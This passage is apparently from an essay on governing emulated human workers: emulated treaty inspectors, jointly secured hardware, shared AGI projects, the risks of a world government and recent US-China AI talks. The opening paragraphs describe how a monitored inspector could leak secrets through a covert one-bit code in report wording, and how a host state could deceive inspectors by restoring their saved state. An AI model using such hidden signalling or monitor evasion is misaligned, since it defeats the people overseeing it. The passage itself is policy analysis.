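Even short messages could carry a code. Suppose an inspector can end her daily report with either "no violation" or "no violations". If her government taught her a code before the scan, this choice lets her send one binary digit a day. A country of 10 million square kilometres contains a billion squares 100 metres on each side, and 30 binary digits are enough to identify one of them, so she could reveal the location of a missile silo in a month. Resetting her wouldn't help if the code specified which digit to send on each date and she could see the silo again each time. It would be safer to let the team send nothing unless it found a violation. Even then, she could use a false alarm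 to bring human inspectors to a site that her government wanted to examine.

Choosing the hardware is a bigger problem. If the inspected country controls the computer, it can feed the inspectors false pictures. It can also save a copy of their state, try a deception, and restore them after each failure until they report that everything is in order. And it may be able to steal the other side's template. Both countries would therefore have to build and guard the computer together. Baker and colleagues say that somebody still has to build small computer clusters that two rivals can jointly secure, so Shulman's scheme depends on solving the same problem as the more conventional ones.

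It would also have to wait until emulation needs fewer chips. At 20,000 chips each, two emulated inspectors would need 40,000, which is more than many of the data centres they were checking would have.

Two distrustful states might eventually accept such teams of emulated inspectors in data centres and chip factories, where a leak would do limited harm and both states would gain from preventing a race. They could copy customs officers or engineers rather than people who knew military secrets. Human inspectors would have to follow up any alarm, because an emulated inspector who had been reset couldn't give evidence. Either state seems much less likely to let the other's copies into its missile bases on the promise that they would forget what they saw.

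Shulman's own version goes much further. The teams would observe and test everyone in the world for violations, and states would keep joining until the system became a singleton. People might well object to having inspectors in their homes, even if they could accept them in a data centre because the inspectors forget what they see.

### Sharing the project or its gains

States could also try to remove the reason for a race by developing the technology together. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note with weakly held conclusions, considers what kind of project would be safest if the first one to build AGI effectively became a world government. It favours a project run by several democratic governments, since the others could resist if one became more authoritarian.

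The note gives three reasons for leaving out the rest of the world. First, the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a global democracy. Second, including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, but only 31 per cent did in the countries most likely to join the project. Third, moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas then including all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. This third argument is weak. The ratios may indicate how many different moral views the project would take into account, but they wouldn't reassure people in China, India or Nigeria, who would still be left out.

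Emulation strengthens the note's case for giving each member country a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a member could gain control by running more copies. One vote per country would give small states far more influence per person than large ones. Fixed shares avoid both problems at first but would become unfair if some populations grew much faster than others. Forethought proposes that the whole arrangement expire after some years so that members have to renegotiate it, as the founding members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

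Renegotiation works only if the members still have something to bargain with. If all the chips were in one country, its government could ignore the others once the agreement expired. Members could protect themselves by keeping some data centres and complete sets of templates on their own territory, although more sites would mean more chances for theft.

Countries outside the project would have reason to steal from it or attack it, so Forethought recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the members won't later violate their sovereignty. If outsiders received the rent from a tenth of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents, at $2 an hour per chip, they would get about $70 billion a year, or $17.50 for each of 4 billion people. That might pay for some vaccines, but it wouldn't replace the wages of a country that had depended on exporting labour. The share would have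 to grow with the economy.

The assurances are harder to provide, for the same reason that a rising country can't easily promise to stay generous. A coalition that no longer needed anyone else could stop paying. It could make its promise more believable by delivering chips in advance to data centres that the poorer countries controlled. But some plans for AI treaties would give the authorities a remote off switch in every chip. If a country's entire workforce ran on such chips, whoever controlled the switch could shut it down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and the countries receiving the chips would have good reason to insist on being among them.

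### The case for a world government, and the fear of one

Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that some problems with copying may be impossible to solve without a singleton. Uploads might copy themselves fast enough to double their population within days. Those who spent time on friendship, music or play would produce less than those who only worked, and would gradually lose their share of the world's resources. In a worse scenario, uploads buy more and more of their mental abilities as separate modules, until the economy is full of complicated systems but nobody is conscious.

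A country could tax the modules and subsidise people who wanted to live more fully. But this would make it less productive, so countries that cared only about output would overtake it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no competitors, could protect such a way of life permanently. It could do so with taxes, secure property rights and a few bans, without interfering much with daily life. A stable alliance of leading powers could do this as well as a world state could.

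As Bostrom says, the argument holds only if competition would favour joyless workers, and nobody knows whether it would. Its urgency also depends on how fast economies grow. At plausible growth rates, a country could keep costly protections for decades while trying to persuade others to adopt them. A treaty among the few countries with many chips might then be enough, with everything else left to national governments.

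But even a narrow treaty could concentrate power. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agreement is governed by an executive council whose initial members are only the United States and China. A similar council for digital workers would in effect decide how large a workforce every other country could have. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier.

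Bostrom warned that a singleton could let an oppressive regime become "global and permanent", and Shulman listed permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of uniform police and armies. Dictatorships have ended because foreign armies defeated them, soldiers refused to shoot, or the dictator died. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. If its army were made up of tested copies, its soldiers might all obey. The ruler could also be an emulation, and wouldn't grow old.

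Even a small risk of tyranny is serious if the tyranny would be permanent. Suppose a world government has a one in a thousand chance each year of becoming a tyranny. If people then have a 1 per cent chance each year of ending it, the world will spend about 9 per cent of its time under tyranny in the long run. If they can never end it, there is a 63 per cent chance that the world will be under tyranny after a thousand years.

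The same arithmetic applies to a divided world if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war that nobody recovers from. The choice depends on which risk is larger, and nobody has a good way to measure either. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer reversible steps. States could set up an inspectorate that counts chips but has no troops, with an expiring mandate and data centres in many countries, and still dissolve it if it went wrong. They would lose that option if they gave a single body control of the world's chips and an army of copies.

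### What have governments agreed so far?

Governments have agreed on very little that would limit digital workers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack.

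Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

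These are principles and a way to keep talking, and they fall far short of letting foreign inspectors count chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty did not exist. Dialogue could still lead to a first practical step, such as each side declaring its largest data centres and checking the other's list against satellite images.

It is unclear whether any official body has considered emulated workers specifically. The American rule on rented chips would still affect them, because its threshold is based on computing power, whatever program uses it. Promises about human control would be much harder to apply. If a government put an emulated general in charge of its missiles, it could say that a human was making the decisions. Its rival could answer that the general was software, and that the promise was meant to keep software from making such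 decisions. States that rely on the word "human" in an agreement will have to settle whether it includes emulations.
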